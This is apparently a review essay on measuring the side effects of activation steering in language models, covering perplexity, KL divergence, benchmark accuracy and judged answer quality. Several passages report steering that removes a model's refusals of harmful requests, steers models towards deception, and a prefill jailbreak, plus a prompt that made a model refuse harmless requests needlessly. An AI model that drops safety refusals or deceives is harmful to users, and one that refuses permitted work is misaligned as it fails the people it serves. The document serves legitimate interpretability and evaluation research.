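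They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. Across models ranging from a few million to several billion parameters, the curve of cross-entropy against steering strength was U-shaped around zero. A slight dip to one side of zero would be easy to miss on such a curve. At high strengths cross-entropy levelled off, because transformers rescale the hidden state before computing the final scores. Once the added vector is long enough, it dominates the rescaled state, and the predictions no longer depend on the prompt.

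### KL divergence as a budget

Since α means different things in different papers, some researchers compare interventions at equal KL divergence rather than equal α. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets a KL budget and estimates each direction's target effect when its KL divergence reaches that budget. For small pushes, the square root of KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to steering strength. Suppose a direction has a KL divergence of 0.01 at one strength and 0.04 at the next, and the budget is 0.0225. The square root of the budget, 0.15, is halfway between the square roots of the two measurements, 0.1 and 0.2, so the estimated effect is halfway between the two measured effects.

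The budget covers only the next token after neutral sentences, not task prompts or longer answers. Neutral sentences help because KL divergence counts every change in the predictions, including the intended one, so a successful intervention would use up budget on task prompts. But damage that is specific to the task or builds up over a long answer goes unmeasured.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the unsteered model p gives "the" a probability of 0.98 and "carrot" 0.02, and the steered model q makes them equally likely. KL(p‖q) is 0.60, but KL(q‖p) is 1.27, because the steered model often produces a word that was very unlikely under the unsteered model. The two values are nearly equal for small changes, so the choice of direction matters mainly under strong steering.

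Duan divides the average KL(p‖q) over contexts by the size of the steering effect. If the effect grows in proportion to strength while KL divergence grows with its square, this ratio roughly doubles each time the strength doubles, so it compares features fairly only when their strengths match. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses KL(q‖p) for whole answers. This equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token, where the steered model has written all the earlier tokens, so it includes accumulated drift that measurements on a fixed text miss. The paper replaces this measure with a simpler approximation because it is hard to optimise directly, since changing the steering also changes the text used for the average.

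### Large differences on WikiText-2

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) shows how much the damage from steering can depend on where the direction comes from. Luikham steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct towards or away from deception at every token in layers 19 to 32, and measured its perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

Luikham computed differences of means from either the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the response. Each method produced four directions, for two kinds of deception (fabrication and omission) in two settings. Prompts in the instructed setting contained an instruction to deceive, while those in the spontaneous setting contained only a reason to. Luikham normalised the directions, so differences in length should not explain differences in damage. The table shows the range of perplexities across the four directions of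 each type and across six random directions. The unsteered model had a perplexity of 4.81.

| Coefficient | From the last prompt token | From the response | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 13.44–17.92 | 63.55–1,313 | 5.67–5.85 |
| −1 | 7.28–8.54 | 13.95–64.51 | 5.12–5.21 |
| −0.5 | 5.23–5.64 | 6.95–7.99 | 4.86–4.90 |
| +0.5 | 5.34–5.78 | 5.52–6.23 | 4.89–4.94 |
| +1 | 7.65–9.12 | 9.35–56.78 | 5.19–5.32 |
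| +1.5 | 14.05–15.89 | 35.50–11,146 | 5.81–6.09 |

The response directions generally did not make up for this with a stronger target effect. In the spontaneous setting, the unsteered model had an average omission score of 49.7 out of 100. Subtracting the spontaneous omission direction taken from the prompt, at a coefficient of −1, lowered the score to 14.0, with a perplexity of 8.54. Subtracting the direction taken from the response raised the score to 55.2, with a perplexity of 64.51.

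The damage grows roughly quadratically with steering strength, as theory predicts for weak steering. For the instructed fabrication direction from the prompt, coefficients of −0.5, −1 and −1.5 raised cross-entropy by 0.08, 0.41 and 1.06 nats. Doubling the strength multiplied the increase by about 5 and tripling it by about 13, slightly more than the factors of 4 and 9 expected from exactly quadratic growth.

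Perplexity on Wikipedia did not always match the coherence of the model's answers. At −1, the two fabrication directions from responses raised perplexity to 48.17 and 44.13, nine or ten times the unsteered value. Yet a judge model, GPT-4.1 Mini, rated the coherence of the answers in the spontaneous setting at 100 and 99 out of 100. At +1.5, the instructed and spontaneous fabrication directions from prompts gave similar perplexities, 15.84 and 15.22, but coherence scores of 95 and 68.

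One possible reason is that Luikham's model always wrote its most probable token. If steering lowers the top token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 but leaves it in first place, the answer stays the same, even though the cross-entropy at that token rises by 1.8 nats. The judge was also lenient. Among answers it scored below 90 for coherence, its average score was about 50, while a human rater's was 24.

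### Repetitive text scores well

When the steered model writes the text, low perplexity can be a warning sign, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Macocco and colleagues scored five examples with a separate model, OLMo2-13B. A passage that just repeated "carrots are carrot" had the lowest perplexity, 4.29. The grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had the highest, 50.31, partly because it is short and uses "carrot" in an unusual way.

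One study compared perplexity with fluency ratings from a larger OLMo2 model. It covered four models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The rank correlation between perplexity and the fluency ratings was 0. For the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, the correlation with the ratings was 0.81.

Perplexity may still be useful within a single steering method, despite the zero correlation. Each of the 48 data points is an average for one combination of model and method, and the methods include prompting and fine-tuning as well as steering. Fine-tuned models tended to write ornate, fluent text with high perplexity, while steered models often wrote repetitive text with low perplexity, so opposite patterns could have cancelled out. The judge's instructions also named repetition as a sign of poor fluency,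 which favours the type-token ratio. Macocco and colleagues caution that the ratio may not detect subtler damage from better steering methods.

Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found the same problem while testing whether steering could leave a hidden watermark in text. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards formal or complex language at α up to 0.4, where α is a fraction of the hidden state's length, lowered the perplexity of its text under the unsteered model to between 0.72 and 0.90 times the normal value. Pletenev attributes this to more generic phrasing. At α = 0.6, perplexity with the formality vector was only 1.15 times the normal value, even though one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop.

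Averaging makes such a collapse hard to see. For example, ten completions of equal length might each have a cross-entropy of 2.0 before steering. After steering, nine become less natural and rise to 2.2, while the tenth falls into a loop and drops to 0.2. The average is still 2.0, although all ten are worse.

Pletenev made two corrections. The first was to use the absolute value of the log of the perplexity ratio, so that falls count as changes as well as rises. This would not catch the invented example, where the ratio is 1. The second was to reject any setting where more than 5% of completions were empty or repetitive, meaning that fewer than half of their four-word sequences were unique. On Qwen, this removed two settings that had seemed acceptable. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it removed no settings beyond those the perplexity limit had already excluded.

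The Llama results also show that random directions are not always as mild as they were in Luikham's experiment. At α = 0.4, a random direction raised the perplexity of the model's text to 1.98 times normal, while the complexity vector raised it by only 3%. How researchers choose random directions therefore affects any comparison with them.

### CircuitSteer's accepted window

To compare steering methods at their best strengths, researchers have to decide how much damage is acceptable. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) divide the perplexity of steered text by that of unsteered text and accept ratios from 0.01 to 1.5. Within this range, they choose the strength that most reduces the unwanted behaviour. They set the range using data separate from the test set, starting with a judge model's fluency ratings and then refining it by reading the outputs.

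The limits allow perplexity to rise by 50% or fall by 99%. Perplexity is never below 1, so it can fall by 99% only if the unsteered perplexity is at least 100. Saadatinia and colleagues report median unsteered perplexities of 27.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 13.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two other sets of prompts. At those levels, even text that repeats one word endlessly would stay above the lower limit. The lower limit may still have excluded something, because a few very improbable texts can raise a mean far above the median.

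This matters because some of the accepted ratios are very low. In tests on Llama with toxic prompts, CircuitSteer's ratios were sometimes between 0.06 and 0.12. A ratio of 0.12 means that cross-entropy fell by 2.1 nats per token, which would be a very large improvement in fluency. Such a low ratio isn't proof of collapse, because unsteered continuations of toxic web text can be erratic, which raises the baseline perplexity. A separate judge model also rated CircuitSteer's text as more fluent than that of the simpler methods when they reduced toxicity strongly. But whether a low ratio reflects collapse, an erratic baseline or better fluency can't be determined from the perplexity window alone.

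The main claim is that CircuitSteer was the only method with an acceptable setting for all eight combinations of model and task. If the window of acceptable ratios were symmetric on a log scale, from 0.67 to 1.5, two of CircuitSteer's eight chosen settings would fall outside it, with ratios of 0.51 and 0.60. Other steering strengths might still qualify for those two combinations.

A more convincing test used harmless prompts, where there was little toxicity to remove. On Gemma-2-2B, CircuitSteer raised median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, while two versions of ordinary difference-of-means steering raised it to 41.8 and 46.0. All three methods had the same low average toxicity.

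### Keeping the target effect out of the damage

A model steered away from toxicity should become worse at predicting toxic text. If 1% of the tokens in a test corpus are toxic and steering adds 2 nats to the loss on each, average cross-entropy rises by 0.02 nats and perplexity by about 2%, even if predictions of the other tokens don't change. Researchers measuring side effects should leave toxic text out of the corpus or score it separately.

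The steered model's own text has the same problem. Saadatinia and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell from 89% to zero, and median perplexity rose from 13.4 to 35.7, which is 2.7 times the unsteered value. The limit in the main comparison was 1.5 times. But refusals tend to use stock phrases that are easy to predict, so some increase would be expected even if the new answers were fluent.

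One solution is to change what the scoring model expects. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave models system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. They scored each answer with the unsteered model, but under a system prompt that asked for the good behaviour:

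H = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, s⁺, q)

Here y is the steered answer, q is the user's question and s⁺ is the good system prompt. Scoring under the original bad prompt would have given an honest answer a low probability, even though an honest answer meant that steering had worked. Answers that the unsteered model wrote under the good prompt were also scored for comparison.

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, cross-entropy was often lowest near the strength that Herbster and colleagues had chosen using a judge model's scores. Two methods that change a token's hidden state only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary showed this pattern for both compassion and honesty. Adding a fixed vector to every token showed it for compassion, but for honesty cross-entropy rose at higher strengths. A low value means an answer resembles what the well-behaved model would write, so cross-entropy combines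 the target effect with fluency. It helps confirm a choice of strength but can't isolate side effects.

Herbster and colleagues scored only the first 50 tokens of each answer because answer lengths varied. Strong steering towards compassion with a fixed vector lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The cutoff makes the comparison fairer but misses any later problems. They tracked repetition separately.

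### Averages and units

An average over many tokens can hide severe damage to a few. Suppose steering leaves 990 of 1,000 tokens unchanged and adds 5 nats to the loss on each of the other ten. Perplexity rises by only 5%, but the model gives those ten tokens less than a hundredth of their former probability. If they are the digits in a calculation, the answer is probably wrong. Reporting the loss on the worst 1% of tokens alongside the mean would reveal this.

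An average over several models can overstate how much steering raises perplexity in most of them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that steering raised average perplexity on ELI5, a set of questions asking for simple explanations, but most of the rise came from one model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct.

Raw perplexities from different papers are rarely comparable, because tokenizers divide text differently. If a sentence has a total negative log-probability of 20 nats, a tokenizer that splits it into ten tokens gives a perplexity of 7.39, and one that splits it into eight gives 12.18. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) scores text with GPT-2 and its tokenizer, while Macocco and colleagues use OLMo2-13B, so their perplexities come from different models and are averaged over different tokens. The corpus also matters, since some kinds of text are easier to predict.

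Dividing by the unsteered value helps but doesn't remove the problem. If steering adds 2 nats to that sentence's total negative log-likelihood, perplexity rises by 22% with ten tokens and 28% with eight. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens gives a figure that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the sentence.

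## Accuracy on benchmark questions

A benchmark score is easier to interpret than perplexity because it depends on the few tokens that carry an answer, while perplexity averages over every token of a text, most of which matter little. Studies that use the same benchmark can still reach opposite conclusions. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMLU accuracy fell from 66% to 46% on one Llama model and from 87% to 73% on a larger one. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the MMLU scores of six steered models as virtually unchanged.

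### From output to score

The quickest way to score a multiple-choice question is with a single pass through the model. The researcher gives the model the question, the options and the word "Answer:", then takes the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as its choice. Some researchers instead compare the probabilities of the options' full texts, usually dividing each log-probability by the option's length so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. Classification works the same way, with labels such as "positive" and "negative" in place of letters.

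Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. When a question calls for a worked answer, the model writes out its reasoning and a program searches the text for the final result, such as a number in a box. On programming benchmarks like HumanEval, a program runs the model's code on test cases.

A one-letter answer changes only when a different option becomes the most probable. Suppose the unsteered model gives A, the right answer, a probability of 0.50 and B 0.30. If steering changes these to 0.41 and 0.39, the model is much less confident, but it still answers A and the score stays the same. If slightly stronger steering changes them to 0.39 and 0.41, the model answers B and the question is marked wrong. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the model's confidence falls, then drop quickly. The average probability of the right answer, which Panickssery and colleagues and Wolf and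 colleagues reported, would show the decline earlier.

Worked answers are more fragile, because one early change, such as a plus sign that becomes a minus, can carry through to the result.

Accuracy also has a floor, because guessing among four options gives 25%. A fall from 65% to 45% therefore halves the model's margin above chance, from 40 points to 20. The accuracy of a model that already scores near 25% can fall almost no further, so researchers can learn very little about damage from steering it.

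The floor disappears when the scoring program has to find an answer in free text. If it finds none, it normally counts the question as wrong, so a model can score below chance. Accuracy is then a product:

accuracy = (share of questions with a readable answer) × (accuracy among those answers)

A model that would answer 80% of questions correctly scores 60% if it leaves out the final line a quarter of the time. This is a real side effect for anyone whose software needs that line, but it isn't evidence that the model has forgotten any facts.

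### An 18-point fall on Llama

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be humorous", the tool generates texts that fit the request and texts that don't, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. They tried 14 requests, mostly about style, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, always at the tool's default strength. They gave the models 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had them reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini graded each response for coherence and for how well it fitted the request.

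| | Unsteered | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: accuracy (%) | 64.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| 8B: requested behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 70B: accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
| 70B: requested behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

The headline drops in accuracy are relative to the prompted model, which received the request in words. Compared with the unsteered model, accuracy dropped by 17.8 points on the 8B model and 12.1 points on the 70B model.

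Those falls are too large to be sampling noise. Each accuracy figure averages 2,394 answers, but these cover only 171 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If we pessimistically assume that the 14 requests add no information beyond one, and ignore the pairing of questions, the 95% margins on the differences are about 10 points for the 8B model and 9 for the 70B.

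The loss of accuracy varied a lot between requests. On the 8B model, steering towards concise or diplomatic answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards humour cut it to 32.2%, and towards educational, accessible answers to 24.7%. The models had to put their choice in an answer tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a missing tag as a wrong answer, so the last figure could reflect missing tags rather than guessing. If 28% of the steered 8B model's answers had lacked a tag and the rest had been as accurate as before, that alone would account for the whole fall from 64.1% to 46.3%. The published averages don't separate missing tags from wrong choices.

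Sprejer and colleagues argue that steering damages more than the wording of responses, because less coherent responses were also less accurate. Responses with a coherence score near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, and those with a score of 5 were right 70–90% of the time. But they note that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherence, so the scoring rule accounts for some of this link. Hard questions may account for more of it, since they can lead to answers that are both muddled and wrong.

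Prompting appears not to reduce accuracy in these results, partly because it changed the models' behaviour so little. It raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for Auto Steer.

### Small changes, with exceptions

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (not the team behind *Inference-Time Intervention*) mainly studied whether steering weakens a model's refusals. They ran MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, to check that weaker refusals were not caused by general damage to the model. They built difference-of-means vectors as Panickssery and colleagues did, added them at one layer, and concluded that accuracy typically changed by less than 5%. Their full results cover three behaviours (short-sighted reward-seeking, opposition to LGBTQ rights, and self-awareness), each at multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5.

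| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU across six steered settings | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 22.0 | 22.0 in all six | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | +12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | −1.6 |

Eight of the 36 changes in accuracy are 5 points or more. On Llama-2-7B, all six settings lowered accuracy, by an average of 6 points, which is too much to call "virtually unchanged". All six also lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-32B, but by less than 2 points each.

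Several other entries look like measurement problems. Gemma's unsteered MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing, and steering did not change it in any setting, even though the TriviaQA score changed by up to 1.1 points. A model that answered every question with the same letter would produce similar results. So Gemma's zero change on MMLU is not evidence that steering was harmless.

The unsteered Qwen2.5-7B scored 20 points below the 3B model from the same family, and only 18.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 37.5% for the 3B. Perhaps the scoring program often failed to parse its answers, in which case steering could have raised its MMLU score by up to 12 points by changing how it formatted them. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than the model gaining that much academic knowledge from being steered either towards opposing LGBTQ rights or away from self-awareness.

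Each of the four Qwen model sizes scored the same on TriviaQA, to one decimal place, in all six steered settings as it did without steering. Yet the same vectors changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, in some cases by tens of points. One possible explanation is that the software did not apply the vectors during the TriviaQA runs.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect, so no single cause of their different results stands out, but answer format is a good candidate. Sprejer and colleagues required a chain of reasoning and a correctly placed tag, so steering could cause errors at many points. Li, Fastowski and colleagues don't describe how they extracted answers. If they compared letter probabilities, they would have missed small shifts. The query-steering experiments on LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct fit this explanation, since accuracy fell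 more on GSM8K, where the model works through a solution, than on ARC.

The results could also depend on which tokens are steered. Li, Fastowski and colleagues say in one place that they steered the prompt tokens and in another that they steered the positions after the prompt. When the answer is a single letter, the model computes it at the last prompt token, so steering that begins after the prompt cannot change it.

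The steering strengths in the two studies also cannot be compared directly, because Auto Steer's default setting and a multiplier of 1.5 are on unrelated scales and neither study reports the length of the added vector relative to the hidden state. Auto Steer changes several features at once, and its requests, such as being funny while answering a physics question, conflict with the task more than most of the behaviours in the other study do.

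Anthropic's older results suggest that steering strength could explain much of the gap. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues steered features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet at a wide range of strengths. Accuracy fell little at moderate strengths, about −5 to 5 on their scale, but deteriorated outside that range. At the extremes, the model was sometimes unusable. Teams running this experiment could therefore have reported almost no loss of accuracy or a severe one, depending on which strengths they tested.

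*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, found a similar trend on small open-weight models. After fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, the researchers subtracted the trait's vector while the model ran. Larger coefficients tended to lower MMLU accuracy. They reported little or no loss when they instead added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The weights adapt to the vector during that training, so the result is weak evidence about steering a finished model.

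### A maths gain from fewer loops

Steering can also raise accuracy substantially. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths by editing its weights without gradient-based training. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%.

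This was a change to the weights, but Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that it is equivalent to a form of activation steering. It changes the hidden state h at token t to

h′ = h + a_t u

where u is a fixed direction and the strength a_t, unlike the usual α, depends on what the model is processing.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains where u and a_t come from. Astra wrote four short pieces of reasoning and a looping version of each, ran all eight through the model, and took the difference between the two groups' means as u. It then looked for neurons in layers 15 and 19 whose outputs pushed the hidden state along u in looping text. For the top 64 in each layer, it multiplied the output's component along u by −5, so neurons that had pushed the model towards looping now pushed it away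 five times as hard.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) measured how much the 64 neurons in each layer wrote along u and found 40–56% more in looping text than in finished answers. The edit is therefore partly self-adjusting and acts more strongly on looping text, where it is needed.

In Astra's own trials, the unedited model scored about 9% on a mix of training problems from GSM8K and MATH. Removing u from every column of the two weight matrices raised this to 33%, and the final version with 64 neurons per layer reached 55%. A control that used a random direction scored 12.5%. So the choice of direction mattered, and disturbing those layers at random would not have broken the loops.

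Syed found that an even simpler intervention, adding one fixed vector in each of the first three layers, also raises accuracy. On the first 96 problems of MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model finished its reasoning on one problem and scored 11.5%. With the three vectors, it finished on 57 and scored 45.8%. Syed got the vectors by training a small weight edit on the model's own correct answers and then working out what that edit added to the hidden states.

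### Ability or completion

Takehi and colleagues attribute the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% to fixing loops, which "lets the model finish answers it could already work out", and not to a sixfold gain in mathematical ability. The best evidence for their interpretation comes from running the unedited model with thinking turned off, its default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent run in which the unedited model, in that setting and with the same token limit, scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the answers were counted. Almost none of its answers reached the limit. The edited model's 48.1% falls inside that range.

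If the edit had improved the underlying ability, it should also have helped with thinking turned off. In a replication by Jonathan Coletti that Novaknown cites, the edit lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to −0.1. Syed measured a fall from 41.0% to 37.2% (p = 0.07). On GSM8K, Coletti found a loss of 1.4 points and Syed a gain of 1.8. The edit therefore seems to lower accuracy slightly or not at all when there are no loops to fix. The maths score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7% after similar treatment.

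Syed's data also distinguish finishing from answering correctly. In the runs below, the model could use up to 32,768 tokens, and an answer counted only if the model ended its reasoning and got the right result. "Small edit" is Syed's own change to 1,398 weights. The last row combines Astra's edit with a larger edit of Syed's at half strength.

| | Finished (%) | Right when finished (%) | Accuracy (%) |
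|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 67.8 | 76.8 | 52.1 |
| Small edit | 87.6 | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| Astra's edit + half-strength edit | 91.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

The middle column covers only the problems each model finished, so it is not a reliable measure of ability. If Astra's version tends to run out of tokens on hard problems, the ones it finishes are easier than average, and 76.8% overstates its ability. A fair comparison would use only problems that both models finish, but the unedited model finishes so few in thinking mode that hardly any would be left.

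The token limit also changes the ranking. At 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the small edit 39.5%. Astra's edit took the lead only between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Counting a correct boxed answer even if the model has not closed its reasoning raises the score for Astra's edit from 52.1% to 55.7%.

The combined edit's 62.2% is the best candidate for a gain in ability, because it is about 10 points above the highest score for the unedited model with thinking off. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the added push makes the model stop once it is done. But the unedited model may also be able to gain those 10 points from long reasoning when it reaches the end. Syed also found that in 94% of answers finished by a model with one of the gradient-trained edits, the unedited model would have given a probability above one half to stopping at the same place. The unedited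 model's difficulty is therefore in reaching a complete answer, since it would usually stop at one.

The evidence of new ability would be more convincing if the steered model fairly reliably solved a set of problems that the unsteered model couldn't solve in, say, 100 attempts with thinking off and a high token limit. The unsteered model should also get the best available settings. For competition maths in thinking mode, Qwen recommends a limit of 81,920 tokens, two and a half times what Takehi and colleagues allowed.

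### Changed answers behind a small difference

Most reported side effects are much smaller than these, often one or two percentage points. A difference that small can result from a few changed answers or from many. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without steering and 690 with it. It may have lost 10 correct answers and gained none, or lost 110 and gained 100.

| | Few changes | Many changes |
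|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 690 | 590 |
| Lost (right, then wrong) | 10 | 110 |
| Gained (wrong, then right) | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong both times | 300 | 200 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.0 point | −1.0 point |
| McNemar's test, exact p | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Approximate 95% interval | −1.6 to −0.4 | −3.8 to +1.8 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions where steering changed whether the answer was correct. If steering had no overall tendency to help or harm, each of those questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. If all ten of ten changed answers were losses, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002. For a split of 110 to 100, it would be above 0.5.

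The error bars follow the same logic. With L lost and G gained out of n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n

which is 0.3 points in the first case and 1.4 in the second. A researcher who forgot that both runs used the same questions, and treated the two accuracies as independent samples, would get a 95% margin of about 4 points in both cases and miss the clear loss in the first.

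The high p-value in the second case means only that the test found no good evidence of a net loss, so steering may still have done harm. More than a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong, which matters to a user who relied on one of the 110 answers that went from right to wrong. Wolf and colleagues' model of random shifts predicts this pattern. The count is a minimum for the number of changed answers, because a question that goes from one wrong answer to another is included in the 200 that were wrong both times.

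A small net loss in accuracy is also hard to detect when many answers change. If about 21% of answers change and true accuracy falls by one percentage point, a researcher needs roughly 16,500 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result, more than the MMLU test set contains. If only 1% of answers change, about 800 questions are enough to detect the same fall.

Some turnover can occur without steering. When a model samples its tokens at random, two unsteered runs will disagree on some questions. If they disagree on 200 out of 1,000, the 210 changes in the second case are not unusual. Running the unsteered model twice would measure this baseline. The baseline matters less when the model always chooses its most probable token, since repeated runs should then be nearly identical.

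Syed counted how many answers changed from wrong to right (gains) and from right to wrong (losses) after an edit of 139,750 weights. On GSM8K in thinking mode, there were 605 gains and 44 losses out of 1,319 problems. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 56.1%, but the losses were about a quarter of the roughly 180 problems that the unedited model had got right. Some of them may be due to random sampling. On HumanEval, the same edit produced 14 gains and 20 losses out of 164 problems. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points (p = 0.39), so the sample is too small to show whether the edit harms programming, but one answer in five switched between right and wrong.

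## Quality of freely written answers

People mostly use chat models to write explanations, summaries, replies and other text. Steering can ruin this kind of output while barely changing multiple-choice scores, because small errors can build up over a long answer. Written answers are also harder to grade, since there is no single correct one, and researchers usually have a judge model grade them.

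### How errors build up

A model that answers with one letter makes one choice and stops. In a written answer it makes hundreds of choices, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. As an invented example, suppose a model steered towards enthusiasm has to explain how to hard-boil an egg:

> Lower the egg into boiling water and wait ten minutes. You will have a wonderful egg! A wonderful egg needs wonderful water, and the wonderful water makes a wonderful, wonderful, wonderful

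The first sentence is fine. Steering made "wonderful" slightly more probable at every point in the text, and eventually the model picked it. Once the word had appeared, it became even more probable, because language models tend to continue patterns already in their input. If the question had been multiple choice, with options of one, ten, forty or ninety minutes, the same model would probably still have chosen ten.

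Longer answers are more likely to contain mistakes. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being a bad choice, a one-token answer will be bad 0.5% of the time, but a 200-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad choice. The damage depends on how quickly the model recovers. If it has a 50% chance of recovering at each token after a mistake, only about 1% of a long text will be bad. If steering cuts that chance to 1%, a third of the text will be bad, even though the model makes its first mistake no sooner.

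Errors also spread inside the model, since steering one token can affect every later token. By the 200th token, the model is working from a steered hidden state, attending to many earlier steered states, and continuing text it wrote under steering.

Steering can make a model loop, but it can also stop the looping, as GPT-6 Astra's edit did with Qwen3.5-0.8B. Wang and colleagues found that a direction built from short, artificial examples of looping was much more effective than one built from Qwen's own output.

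### What each measure can detect

No single measure covers every way that an answer can go wrong.

| Measure | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency grade | Garbled grammar, loops | Fluent text that is false or off-topic |
| Coherence grade | Rambling, self-contradiction | False claims in a well-organised answer |
| Relevance grade | Drift away from the question | Mistakes in an answer that stays on topic |
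| Human ratings | Most problems a careful reader would notice | Rare failures, because people can read only so many answers |
| Repetition count | Loops, overused phrases | Nonsense that doesn't repeat itself |
| Length | Padding, answers that stop early or never end | Anything about the content |
| Overlap with a reference text | Missing content | False statements that reuse the right words |

A common measure of repetition is Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. "Very good very good very good" contains five two-word sequences, but only two are different, so it scores 0.4. Longer texts naturally reuse more phrases, so Distinct-2 is only comparable between answers of similar length.

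ROUGE measures how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "The bank raised interest rates on Monday", the answer "The bank cut interest rates on Monday" shares six of its seven words and gets a single-word ROUGE score of 0.86, despite reversing the meaning. BERTScore measures the similarity of the texts using another model's internal representations, so paraphrasing lowers the score less, but the score still doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

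### An early test with open-ended questions

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues argued in *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) that multiple-choice tests were an unrealistic check on a chat model. They instead used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as maths, coding and roleplay, and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of 10.

The researchers steered Llama-2-7b-chat to resist harmful requests by adding vectors at every token in layers 2 to 22. In the attack shown in the table below, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

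| Multiplier | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 6.53 | 6.24 | 6.05 | 4.67 |
| Successful attacks (%) | 92 | 88 | 86 | 74 |

The last step cost 1.38 points, nearly three times as much as the first two combined, though it also brought most of the benefit.

To reduce the damage, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned the model to keep its predictions on ordinary questions close to the original's while random steering vectors were active. At −0.5, this raised the MT-Bench score from 6.05 to 6.43, recovering about 80% of the loss. The score also rose at −0.75, from 4.67 to 5.17, but this was only 27% of the loss. The attack still succeeded 74% of the time at −0.75, so the fine-tuning had not simply cancelled the steering.

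A fluent answer can still score low on MT-Bench if it is unhelpful, such as when the model refuses a harmless request. Two system prompts that told the model to be more suspicious cut its score to 3.54 and 4.44 without any steering. Stickland and colleagues read the answers and found that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. Needless refusals could also explain some of the drop in score under steering, since the steering vectors came from examples of refusals.

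The experiment also shows why researchers need to measure quality alongside the target effect. A separate set of jailbreak tests used GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge and instructed it to count nonsensical output as harmless, so a model that produced only gibberish after steering would have appeared completely safe.

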